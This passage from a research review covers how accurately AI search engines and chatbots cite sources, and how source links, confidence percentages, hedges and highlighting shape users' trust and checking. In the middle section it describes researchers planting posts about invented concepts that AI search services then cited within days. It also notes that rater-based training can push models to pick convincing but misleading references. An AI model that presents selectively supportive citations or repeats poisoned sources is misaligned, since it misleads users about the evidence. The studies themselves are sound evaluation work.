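Part of the problem is that many true answers appear in no source that a model could quote. For example, hardly any pages explain that Red Bull does not cause wings to grow. GopherCite did correctly answer that people use all of their brain, because articles debunk the myth that they use only 10%. The raters' comments suggest they knew some of the supported claims weren't literally true, but their instructions hadn't prepared them for satire or fiction.

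WebGPT may have done better on this test because OpenAI told its raters to look for trustworthy references, while GopherCite accepted any page Google returned. However, the two systems differ in many other ways, and WebGPT also quoted bad sources, including in an answer that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

An exact quotation from a serious page can also mislead, for example if it comes from a study that other researchers failed to replicate. Nakano and colleagues warn that their training gives models an incentive to pick references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. In the Einstein case, a model could quote one of the many pages that repeat the myth. A rater who saw only that quotation and didn't know the story was false would probably mark the answer as supported. Both teams suggest having a second model search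 for evidence against each claim.

### Measuring support

Researchers usually measure citation quality with two numbers. Citation recall is the share of an answer's sentences that the cited pages fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. If the cited pages fully support six of an answer's ten sentences, its recall is 60%. If nine of its twelve citations support their sentences, its precision is 75%.

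Measuring both recall and precision makes it harder to inflate either one. Adding dozens of links to every sentence might raise recall, but most of the links would be irrelevant, which would lower precision. Citing a source for only one easy sentence could give perfect precision but low recall.

A link that supports only part of a sentence counts towards precision if the sentence's links together support all of it. For example, the sentence "Einstein received the 1921 Nobel Prize and died in Princeton" might have one link for the prize and another for his death in Princeton. Both links count towards precision, and the sentence counts towards recall. Without the Princeton link, the sentence wouldn't count towards recall, and the prize link wouldn't count towards precision.

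Neither number measures whether a sentence is true. A true sentence without a link lowers recall, and a false sentence raises it if the cited page contains the same error. Factual precision is different because the checker looks for its own evidence instead of relying on the pages the answer cites.

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) used these definitions in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, an early audit of four commercial products. They asked each product 1,450 questions, including past Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Then 34 trained crowdworkers compared the answers with the cited pages.

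| Product (early 2023) | Citation recall | Citation precision | Helpfulness rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

YouChat lowers the average recall considerably, since the other three products averaged 65%. Recall was also higher for Google searches with a short answer on Wikipedia (63%) than for the essay questions (44%), which few pages answer directly.

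Of the four products, the one with the least precise citations was rated most helpful, and the one with the most precise citations was rated least helpful. Four products are too few to show a general rule, and their ratings differed by less than a third of a point. But Liu, Zhang and Liang have a plausible explanation. Text copied from a page is sure to be supported by that page, but it may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution. Training that rewarded only raters' choices could favour answers that look more helpful but have weaker citations.

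### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Recent audits of general search, medicine and news cover newer models, and most use software instead of human judges. The error rates they report vary widely. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how websites get into AI answers, reports that Xu and colleagues classified about 11% of 98,020 claims as insufficiently supported. In medicine, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that between 50% and 90% of the responses from seven models were not fully supported by the sources they cited, according to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* About 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported.

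Rates for whole responses and rates for single claims aren't comparable. If each claim independently has an 11% chance of lacking support, 69% of responses with ten claims will contain at least one unsupported claim.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown with search results, on medical questions. An automated checker compared 12,175 statements with the pages cited for them and judged 47.1% to be supported. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. Counting those as unsupported, as the 2023 audit did, gives a recall of about 33%. Support rates were similar for high-risk questions, where mistakes could do more harm (46.4%), and low-risk ones (45.0%).

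The share of citations that support the text depends heavily on how strictly support is defined. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.6 and GLM-5.1, on biomedical research questions. Almost all the papers and records they cited existed, but GLM-5.1 made up some references, mostly clinical-trial registration numbers. Of 4,649 citations to real sources, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. The support rate is therefore 37% if only full support counts and 84% if partial support also counts. A second AI judge found a lower rate of wrong papers, 10.6%.

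Checkers can also be too strict. VeriScore wrongly rejected many claims in tests by Amatya and colleagues, so some statements that other software labels unsupported may in fact be supported. Checkers can miss subtle mismatches too. The audits show that a link is still weak evidence that the page supports the whole sentence, but their questions, units and judges differ too much to show whether citations have become more accurate since 2023.

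Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines and concluded that all of them were bad at citing news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) examined whether products that cite more often are also more accurate. Of six models, Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 84.7% of responses, but answered 93.7% of questions correctly. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of responses and answered 85.0% of questions correctly. Across the six models, the correlation between citing and accuracy was weak and not statistically significant, although a test with six models could detect only a very strong correlation.

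The same audit found fewer citations and lower accuracy in Hindi than in other languages and regions. It suggests that both result from searches in Hindi turning up too little relevant material.

### Which pages get cited

A page can support a sentence and still be unreliable, so the choice of sources needs to be measured separately. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, put the same questions to ten AI search services, some mainly Chinese and some mainly English. The services gave 17,211 citations to 6,356 websites. The 20 most-cited websites received 70.8% of the citations on the service with the most concentrated choices and 20.5% on the service with the least concentrated.

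The most-cited sites also differed between services. On average, two services shared about seven of their top 20. *From Prompt to Recommendation* reports that Grossman and colleagues found little overlap even among the sources shown by Google's own Search, AI Overviews and Gemini. A user who asks two services the same question may therefore get partly different evidence, which is useful as a second opinion, but neither list is simply a ranking of the best pages.

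The quality of cited sources is harder to measure than their concentration. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* describes an audit by Vykopal and colleagues in which 71.4% to 86.3% of sources were credible, depending on the assistant and the topic. In another audit, Allaham and Diakopoulos ran 19,154 cited pages through a detector for AI-generated text, which flagged about 16%. Such detectors make mistakes, and AI-written pages can be accurate, but several links to pages written by models may provide less independent evidence than they seem to. In July 2026, Euronews reported a more serious failure in how chatbots choose sources (*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet*).

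Training on user votes wouldn't necessarily make models cite more authoritative sources. Miroyan and colleagues found that Search Arena voters slightly favoured answers that cited technology sites, community blogs and social media, and slightly disfavoured those that cited Wikipedia. The voters may have had good reasons, because an encyclopedia article is often too broad for a specific question or out of date for a question about the news.

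A page's layout affects how often a model cites it. Selvam and Ghosh took 113 pairs of pages from their agent's searches. Both pages in each pair appeared in the same search and supported the same fact. They rewrote one page of each pair as continuous prose and as text with headings and lists, keeping its facts the same. The model then wrote its answer again with everything else unchanged. The structured version received 0.5 more citations per answer than the prose version, from an average of about 2.7.

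The total number of citations didn't rise, and the other page in the pair lost almost nothing. The experiment didn't establish whether structure also makes a page more likely to be cited at all, since the estimated 4.5-percentage-point increase could be due to chance. The two versions also differed somewhat in wording, so layout may not explain the whole effect.

Citation rates differed much more by position in the search results, but most of that difference disappeared in a controlled test. The agent cited 85.1% of pages that first appeared at the top of a search and 42.8% of those that first appeared fifth. When Selvam and Ghosh swapped the positions of the two pages in a pair, the higher position raised a page's chance of being cited by 7.9 percentage points in the main experiment and not at all in a second one. Pages near the top are presumably more relevant to begin with.

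Newly published posts can become cited sources within days. Liu, Hong and colleagues invented a concept that didn't exist anywhere on the web and posted articles about it on public sites that AI search services often cite. Eight of ten services cited the articles within a week. Of 22 publishing sites the researchers examined, 15 made it fairly easy for a new user to open an account and post. Some companies publish such material for a fee. The researchers paid one $14 to publish material on another made-up topic, and one search service cited it within an hour.

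False pages can easily change an answer about an invented concept, because no accurate pages compete with them. Liu, Hong and colleagues don't claim that anyone can reliably change an answer on a well-covered subject. The risk is greater for obscure people, new products and breaking news, where there may be only a few posts to find. Standard audits wouldn't catch the problem, because a page that makes a false claim fully supports an answer that repeats it.

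Menick and colleagues argue that developers can't solve this with a fixed list of approved sites, since even Wikipedia contains errors and no list would cover every topic. Developers could have raters score the trustworthiness of sources, as OpenAI did for WebGPT, but a rater who doesn't know a subject may find it as hard to judge the publisher as the claim.

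## What displayed sources do to readers' judgement

Many links don't support the sentences they follow, so readers who want to rely on an answer have good reason to open them. Some researchers studying displayed sources ask how much people trust an answer, others record whether people check its sources, and a few test whether people end up with the right answer. A source indicator can improve one of these outcomes without improving the others.

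### Trust, checking and accuracy

Trusting an answer more helps readers when it is right and hurts them when it is wrong. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Readers either accept each answer or choose the opposite. The table shows how many questions readers get right under different hypothetical conditions.

| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Questions readers get right |
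|---|---|---|---|
| No indicator | 70% | 70% | 62 |
| Indicator that raises trust in everything | 80% | 80% | 68 |
| Indicator that separates right from wrong | 80% | 50% | 74 |
| Readers accept everything | 100% | 100% | 80 |

If the chatbot is right a share q of the time, and an indicator changes acceptance of right answers by R and of wrong answers by W, readers' accuracy changes by

qR − (1 − q)W

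The indicator in the second row raises accuracy by six points, but only because the chatbot is usually right. Readers accept 16 wrong answers instead of 14, and telling them to trust the chatbot would have had the same effect. An indicator helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if R is greater than W. Even then, as the last two rows show, readers can do worse than if they had accepted everything, because they still reject some right answers.

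Checking a source is one way to create a difference between R and W. It takes time, though, and a reader can still misunderstand the page or find nothing relevant on it.

### What references do to trust

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested how different ways of presenting AI search answers affected trust among 4,927 US adults. Each person read Google's AI-written answers to nine search queries, on topics such as gun control and adult vaccines. Everyone read the same text, but the researchers randomly assigned people to different presentations. Participants rated each answer on seven-point scales for five qualities, including accuracy and bias, and the trust score was the average of these ratings. The table compares each version with the plain AI answer.

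| Change to the plain AI answer | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Reference links | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Coloured highlighting of certain and uncertain statements | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Explanation of how AI search works | −0.01 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Share of users who found such answers helpful | +0.02 (not significant) | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Presented as an ordinary search result | +0.04 (uncertain) | +0.14 |

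References raised trust by about a tenth of a point, a small effect. To test whether the quality of the references mattered, the researchers replaced one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust was 0.02 lower for those answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants gave no sign of noticing a bad link even on the first query, where they spent the most time.

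The other links in those answers still worked, so the experiment tested whether people notice one bad reference, not whether they would trust a list of invented ones. The margin of error for the effect of irrelevant links is also larger than the whole effect of adding references, so irrelevant links may have reduced trust by more than the estimated average.

Li and Aral showed participants invented user feedback, telling some that between 65% and 95% of users had found such answers helpful, and others that between 5% and 35% had. Trust scores were 0.21 points lower among participants shown the low figures than among those shown the high ones. The high figures raised trust and the low ones lowered it, so the two effects nearly cancel out in the table. The percentages were random, so this difference in trust did not depend on the quality of the answers.

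Statements were highlighted green if they had valid references and orange if the researchers had found conflicting evidence online. People saw answers with both colours or only orange, but never only green. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting reduces trust whether it signals high or low confidence, but their estimates support this only for low confidence. Trust was 0.34 points lower with orange alone than with both colours. If people saw the two versions about equally often, the version with both colours left trust almost unchanged.

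The explanation, adapted from Google's own, described high-quality web results as a safeguard against made-up information. It had no effect on average but raised trust among people who had never used generative AI.

None of this shows whether participants judged the answers more accurately, because the researchers didn't vary whether the answers were right. At least one answer was badly wrong. Google's answer on how governments fight inflation recommended higher spending and lower taxes, and cited an article about fighting deflation. An indicator that lowered trust in that answer would have been useful.

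### One citation or five

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. Each person saw either zero, one or five citations with every answer. Some people were shown web pages that a Google search had found for the answer, while others were shown random pages that the system had found for other participants' questions. People rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

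Readers trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, but valid citations increased trust further. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. The test comparing numbers of citations treated about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave ten, so the differences are less certain than they appear.

The citations appeared only as numbers in brackets, and people had to hover over a number to see the web address. They did this for 9.8% of the answers that had citations. They could not otherwise have known whether a citation was random, so the lower trust in random citations must come from those answers or from chance differences between the groups.

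When people checked a random citation, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as for answers with no citations (7.73). People who checked tended to trust answers less in general. Ding and colleagues interpret checking as a sign of distrust, but people may also have lost trust because of what they found.

### Sources beside right and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured all three outcomes and controlled whether the answers were right. They gave 308 people eight hard questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional chatbot called Theta answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Some answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources or both. People then gave their own final answer to each question.

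The table shows how often readers agreed with Theta. The last two columns, calculated from these rates, show how many questions readers would get right with a chatbot that was right half the time, as Theta was, and with one that was right 90% of the time.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Readers correct, chatbot 50% right | Readers correct, chatbot 90% right |
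|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Sources on their own raised acceptance of right answers by 6.2 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10.0. This is the clearest evidence that displayed sources can improve judgement as well as trust. Explanations made people accept more of both right and wrong answers.

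Sources helped less when answers came with an explanation, as most chatbot answers do. Adding sources to an explanation reduced acceptance of wrong answers by only 5.9 points, to 76.9%, which is nearly as high as when people saw only the answer.

Sources also made people more confident in their final answers when Theta was wrong. Average confidence was 5.43 out of 7 with sources alone and 4.92 with nothing added.

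The best format depends on how accurate the chatbot is. Sources without an explanation worked best for Theta, but by the same calculation, an explanation with sources works better once a chatbot is right more than about 57% of the time. This assumes people would treat a more accurate chatbot the same way, which is doubtful because they might learn to check it less.

The study tested sources under favourable conditions, since all of them were real and relevant. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or poor sources might make matters worse by adding unearned credibility. But the questions were hard for readers. Fewer than half of people in a pilot test had got them right, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than the right ones.

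Contradictions in the text had a larger effect than links did. One of Theta's wrong answers included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. Only three wrong answers had self-contradictory explanations, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap.

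### How often people open sources

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 regular AI users in the United States, and 94.7% said they verified answers sometimes but not always. Reviewing the AI's sources was among the most common methods they reported.

Records of what people do show much less checking of sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed a month of browsing by 900 US adults who agreed to install tracking software. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked on a source cited in the overview in only about 1% of visits to result pages that had one.

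*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study of several chatbots. ChatGPT's references drew the most attention, but people hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked them about 12% of the time. Satisfaction was high even with systems whose references were less accurate.

| Study and setting | What counted as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|
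| Chapekis and colleagues, everyday Google searches | Clicking a source cited in an AI Overview | About 1% of visits |
| Ding and colleagues, people's own questions | Moving the mouse over a citation | 9.8% of answers |
| *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, ChatGPT | Clicking a reference | About 12% |
| Kim and colleagues, hard questions online | Opening at least one of three sources | 25.8% of answers |
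| Kim and colleagues, interviews in which people thought aloud | Opening a source | 63.8% |

The survey and the records can both be right, because someone who checks one answer in twenty does verify answers some of the time. The last two rows suggest that people check much more when a researcher is watching, although the tasks also differed. Experiments may therefore overstate how much sources help in everyday use.

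The 1% figure counts only clicks on the first three cited sources. Chapekis and colleagues also collected the search pages in April, after the searches had taken place, so some overviews may have changed. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for differences between users and types of query, but this doesn't prove that overviews caused it.

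Many searches are trivial, so a low rate of checking would be fine if people checked the answers that are likely to be wrong. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, when answers came with sources alone, participants checked right and wrong answers about equally often, opening at least one source for 28.2% of right answers and 27.9% of wrong ones. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source and 45 opened one every time.

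When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open them. Even those who opened a source got most of these questions wrong, although the pages were real and relevant. More careful people may be more likely to open sources, which could explain some of the gap between the two groups.

Hedged wording might lead readers to check sources when an answer is doubtful. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park, 2025) reports a pilot in which the phrase "I'm not sure" raised source checking from 30% to 70%, but only six people took part.

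### Ways of showing a source

Bare links and numbered citations take the most work to check, since the reader has to open a page and find the relevant sentence. The work grows with the number of citations, and in *Synthetic Sources? (2026)*, an audit of four AI search engines, answers with citations in the text had an average of nine.

He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, compared four ways of displaying a chatbot's sources. They asked 372 people to write a short argumentative essay on a policy question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care, with help from a chatbot that searched the web. All four designs showed each source's title, website and a short extract, but in different places.

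| Design | Sources opened per person | Total time reading them |
|---|---|---|
| List that expands when clicked | 4.5 | 69 seconds |
| Card that appears under the mouse | 1.2 | 23 seconds |
| List below the answer | 2.2 | 41 seconds |
| Sidebar with each source beside its citation | 2.6 | 52 seconds |

People opened the most sources when the extracts were hardest to reach. Some readers probably found what they needed on the cards without clicking further, so fewer openings don't necessarily mean less checking. Individuals also varied widely around the averages. All participants had to cite at least four sources, so these numbers are weak evidence of how often people would open sources by choice.

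He and Liu found no significant difference in trust between the designs. They then had a language model score the essays for critical thinking. Essays written with the sidebar scored lower than those written with the expanding list when the chatbot had cited few sources, and higher when it had cited many. The estimated scores were equal at very roughly 18 citations per conversation, and the average was about 26. The researchers suggest that a sidebar saves people from having to remember where each piece of evidence was.

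However, the number of citations wasn't randomly assigned. It depended partly on how much people asked, and more engaged people may have used the sidebar better. The score also measured how well the essays used evidence, not whether their claims were true. The experiment gives some reason to prefer a sidebar for research with many sources, but no reason to expect it to help people catch a false answer to a simple question.

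A quotation from the source further reduces the work of checking. Eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed liked seeing which words came from the source, and tended to prefer panels that expand within the answer over pop-ups. All eight were under 30, and their preferences don't show that quotations improve judgement. A quotation can also mislead. GopherCite used one to support the claim that Red Bull gives you wings.

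*Attribution Gradients (2025)* describes an interface that splits a complex sentence into single claims and shows extracts that support or contradict each one. The reader can jump from an extract to the passage in the original document. The interface could expose a selective quotation if the system finds the contrary evidence and classifies it correctly.

A model can also explain whether the source supports the answer. *To Believe or Not To Believe (2026)* compares this with showing the full document or passages retrieved from it. An explanation is quicker to read than a document, but the reader has to trust a second piece of model-written text. Theta's explanations, which justified the answer instead of assessing the source, made people accept more wrong answers. An explanation that pointed out a mismatch between the source and the answer might have a different effect.

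Source counts are easy to display but are a weak guide to accuracy. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted at least ten good sources, while others thought one credible source was enough. Ding and colleagues found that chatbot users trusted answers with one citation as much as answers with five, whereas Search Arena voters preferred answers with more citations. A product could raise its count by adding pages that repeat one another, which would make the answer look better supported without adding evidence.

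### Labels for the publisher

An interface can also label the publisher by type, such as "government agency" or "user post", or rate its reputation. Type is usually easier to establish, because rating reputation requires someone to decide what makes a publisher reliable and how much each failing should count.

A label showing each source's type could help with fake articles like those that Liu, Hong and colleagues got AI search services to cite. Readers who saw that the only evidence came from a recent user post might be more cautious. The label would be less useful when a reputable page doesn't support the sentence that cites it. A favourable label on such a page could raise trust in a wrong answer as much as in a right one.

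The experiments by Li and Aral, Kim and colleagues, Ding and colleagues, and He and Liu did not vary publishers' reputations, so they offer only indirect evidence about reputation labels. A direct test would need to pair high and low ratings with both right and wrong answers. It should include wrong answers that misreport a reliable page, because a reputation label is most likely to mislead readers in those cases.

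Whoever assigns the ratings will have limitations. The company that runs the chatbot can label every page it retrieves, but it would be grading sources that its own product selected. An outside organisation would be more independent but would have to cover the thousands of sites that AI search services cite. Ratings from users would be cheaper, but in the experiment by Li and Aral, even random helpfulness figures changed people's trust.

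Users may want to dispute a publisher's rating or the use of a particular page, and these complaints need different remedies. Someone who thinks a newspaper's rating is unfair needs to know who assigned it, when and by what criteria, and needs a way to request a review. If an article doesn't support the chatbot's claim, the complaint should go to the chatbot's developer, and the remedy is to correct the answer or its citation, not the newspaper's rating.

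## Confidence labels, percentages and highlighted text

A confidence indicator describes the chatbot's answer, unlike a publisher label, which describes a source. It can be a percentage, a label such as "low confidence", a coloured phrase or a hedge in the text. Indicators that look identical may come from very different calculations, so their usefulness depends partly on what the underlying score measures.

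### Where a displayed score comes from

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes three ways to estimate a model's uncertainty: using the probabilities the model gave to its words, comparing several answers to the same question, and asking the model how sure it is. A fourth way is to check the answer's claims against retrieved text.

Word probabilities require almost no extra computation, because the model already calculates them as it writes. When a word consists of several pieces, Villavicencio and colleagues take the geometric mean of the pieces' probabilities. If three pieces have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.95, the mean is 0.75, so the interface shows 25% uncertainty. However, the probability of the whole word is the product of the three, 0.43.

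Neither number is the probability that the statement is true. In "Einstein grew up in Munich", the model may give "Munich" a low probability because "a middle-class family" would also fit. In the sentence about mathematics, it may give "failed" a high probability because many pages repeat the myth. An interface that coloured improbable words red would then mark the true claim but not the false one.

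Software measures agreement by sending the model the same question repeatedly and counting how many answers mean the same thing. If the model writes that Einstein failed mathematics in eight of ten answers, the score is 80%. This method handles different wordings better and can catch invented details that change from one attempt to the next. But ten answers take about ten times as much computation as one, and a mistake that the model makes consistently gets a high score.

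The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one, but trained models are often overconfident. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites an experiment by Harsha and colleagues in which models' stated confidence averaged 94%, regardless of the quality of their explanations.

Checking claims against retrieved text brings in outside evidence, but the resulting score still measures support rather than truth.

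### What people take "85% confident" to mean

Warren and colleagues showed their eight interviewees mock-ups of a chatbot conversation about a medicine's side effects that used different confidence indicators. Some people understood a percentage as the probability that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between meanings during the interview.

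The difference between the first two meanings can be large. If each of an answer's ten claims independently has an 85% chance of being right, the whole answer will be free of errors only about 20% of the time.

Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, though some found them vague without an explanation of how the system had calculated them. Several would use the confidence shown to decide how much to check an answer. They thought low confidence in a correct answer would be confusing but acceptable. High confidence in a wrong answer would damage their trust, and one said it would probably make him stop using AI.

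In the survey of 1,000 people, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot lacks confidence in its health advice, compared with 59% for everyday questions and 42% for games and role-play. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways respondents checked answers.

### Labels and percentages beside right and wrong answers

For their experiment, Warren and colleagues recruited 5,151 US adults who used AI at least once a month. Each person saw a screenshot of one question and answer, about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of the blood-pressure drug labetalol. Some people saw a right answer and others a wrong one. The wrong labetalol answer, for example, gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

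Some people saw no indicator. The others saw one of five:

- a high- or low-confidence label under the answer
- the same information in a more prominent chat bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the sources
- source icons with confident or doubtful wording, such as "Plant experts agree".

The researchers themselves marked answers as high- or low-confidence, using both marks on right and wrong answers. On average, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The averages for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. The marks carried no information about correctness, but they changed people's ratings about as much as correctness did. The researchers found no sign that the marks' effect differed between right and wrong answers.

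The type of indicator made little difference. People trusted answers with confidence labels or source icons slightly more than answers with percentages, but no type reliably made answers seem more accurate than the others did. People rated source icons with matching wording highest for giving them enough information to judge accuracy, at 3.50, compared with 3.34 for the chat bubble. Ratings from people who saw an indicator often didn't differ from those of people who saw none.

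Warren and colleagues then told all participants whether the answer was right and asked again about trust. The differences between indicator types disappeared, and participants now trusted right answers far more than wrong ones. Trust fell most when an answer marked high-confidence proved wrong, so the researchers suggest that indicators should err on the side of caution. Part of that larger fall may have been the loss of the extra trust that the mark had created.

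Because the marks were unrelated to correctness, the experiment can't show how well an accurate indicator would work. If high-confidence marks appeared mostly beside right answers, the same shift in judgement would help people, though it was small, at 0.15 points. Participants also saw a static image of one exchange and had no decision to make. Someone who used a product for months might learn how far to trust its percentages, or to ignore them.

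### Hedged wording

The wording of the answer itself can also signal doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases. The table shows some of the results.

| Opening phrase | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
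| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

These figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The large differences show that people can react to a hedge more strongly than its wording warrants. Taken literally, "I'm not 100% sure" admits only a little doubt, but people almost never relied on answers that began with it, probably in part because of the word "maybe".

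Villavicencio and colleagues adapted their procedure from an earlier experiment in which about 400 people answered eight medical questions. Most had help from a chatbot that was right half the time. In one version, the chatbot opened a random half of its answers with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but". Agreement with the chatbot fell from 81% to 75%, and the share of questions people answered correctly rose from 64% to 73%. Impersonal hedges such as "It's unclear, but" had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

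The hedges helped even though they were unrelated to which answers were wrong. When a chatbot is wrong half the time, almost anything that makes people rely on it less and check more can help. People who had no chatbot answered 74% of questions correctly. If the chatbot were usually right, relying on it less could lower accuracy.

Hedges have to reflect the model's chance of being right if they are to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes that phrases such as "I think" and "probably" often don't match a model's internal confidence. According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Jackson and colleagues found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. Users may most need to know how uncertain an answer is in those cases. The same paper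 mentions a fine-tuning method by Eikema and colleagues that made hedges better calibrated.

### Colouring the doubtful phrases

A single hedge or percentage doesn't show which part of an answer is doubtful. In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) tested colours and scores for separate parts of an answer in two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees. In the first, people read an answer about Beyoncé's films that was roughly half wrong, next to a Wikipedia extract they were told to treat as accurate. The second used a medical question and a human-resources question.

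All participants first saw the plain answer, then versions with markings colored from red (unsupported) to green (supported). They rated each version from 1 to 7 for how much they trusted the system and how easy it was to check the answer.

| Design | Trust, first experiment | Trust, second experiment | Ease of checking, first | Ease of checking, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No marking | 2.63 | 2.75 | 4.29 | 4.81 |
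| Every phrase coloured | 3.31 | 3.67 | 4.74 | 5.03 |
| Only doubtful phrases coloured | 3.22 | 3.38 | 4.53 | 4.58 |
| Score beside every phrase | 3.21 | 3.55 | 4.38 | 4.51 |
| Score beside every term | 3.54 | 2.94 | 4.32 | 3.57 |

Colouring every phrase was the most popular design in the second experiment, where people ranked all the designs together. It increased trust in both experiments, but the improvement in ease of checking was statistically significant only in the first. Scores beside single terms made checking harder in the second experiment, perhaps because its answers had many more terms to mark.

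People trusted the system more after it had marked half of its answer as wrong. This can be reasonable, because a system that points out its mistakes can deserve more trust than one that presents everything as equally reliable. Do and colleagues found that people who had thought the plain answer was accurate lowered their trust when they saw the markings, while the others raised theirs, which the researchers interpret as better-calibrated trust. However, only 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second initially thought the answer was accurate. Groups with unusually high or low first ratings also tend to move toward the middle when they rate something again.

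The experiments measured trust, ease of checking and preference, but not whether people found more of the errors. The markings were also better than a real product's are likely to be. The researchers wrote the scores by hand in the first experiment. In the second, they calculated them by comparing the altered answer with a correct version, which a product wouldn't have.

In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 26 creative professionals to develop climate-related stories with a working AI assistant that quoted from 162 documents. Each person used two versions of the assistant, both with numbered citations. One version also underlined quotations in green for a close match with the source, yellow for a partial match and red for a weak one. Clicking an underlined quotation opened the document at the quoted passage.

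People moved the mouse over a citation or quotation an average of 3.5 times in the plain version and 21.4 times in the version with underlines. Most of this increase came from having more things to point at. The quotations weren't interactive in the plain version, and underlines accounted for 95% of the mouse movements in the other. People opened an average of 1.8 sources in the plain version and 2.6 in the underlined one, a difference that could be due to chance. Average trust rose from 4.58 to 5.11 out of 7.

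The colours directed attention to doubtful quotations. People who pointed at both low-confidence and high-confidence underlines looked at each low-confidence one 3.2 times on average and each high-confidence one 0.9 times. Xu and colleagues checked all 84 quotations marked yellow or red and found that 79 were wrong, mostly because the model had invented them or attributed them to the wrong source. They didn't report a similar check of the other 1,256 quotations, so the number of errors the system missed is unknown.

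This score is unusually easy to interpret because it measures whether the quoted words appear in the document. It doesn't measure whether they are true, so text with a green underline can still be wrong or out of date. One participant thought the assistant's statements about hydrogen were factually wrong, and another noticed outdated sources.

### One score for the answer or one for each step

Villavicencio and colleagues tested how finely an interface should break down the uncertainty in a chatbot's answers. They gave 192 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions, along with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for each answer. A second saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. A third saw uncertain words shaded red, and a fourth saw no scores. Everyone could open links or search the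 web before deciding.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.0% | 47.2% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.8% | 56.3% | 61.7% |
| Each argument | 81.6% | 50.6% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.1% | 58.3% | 64.8% |

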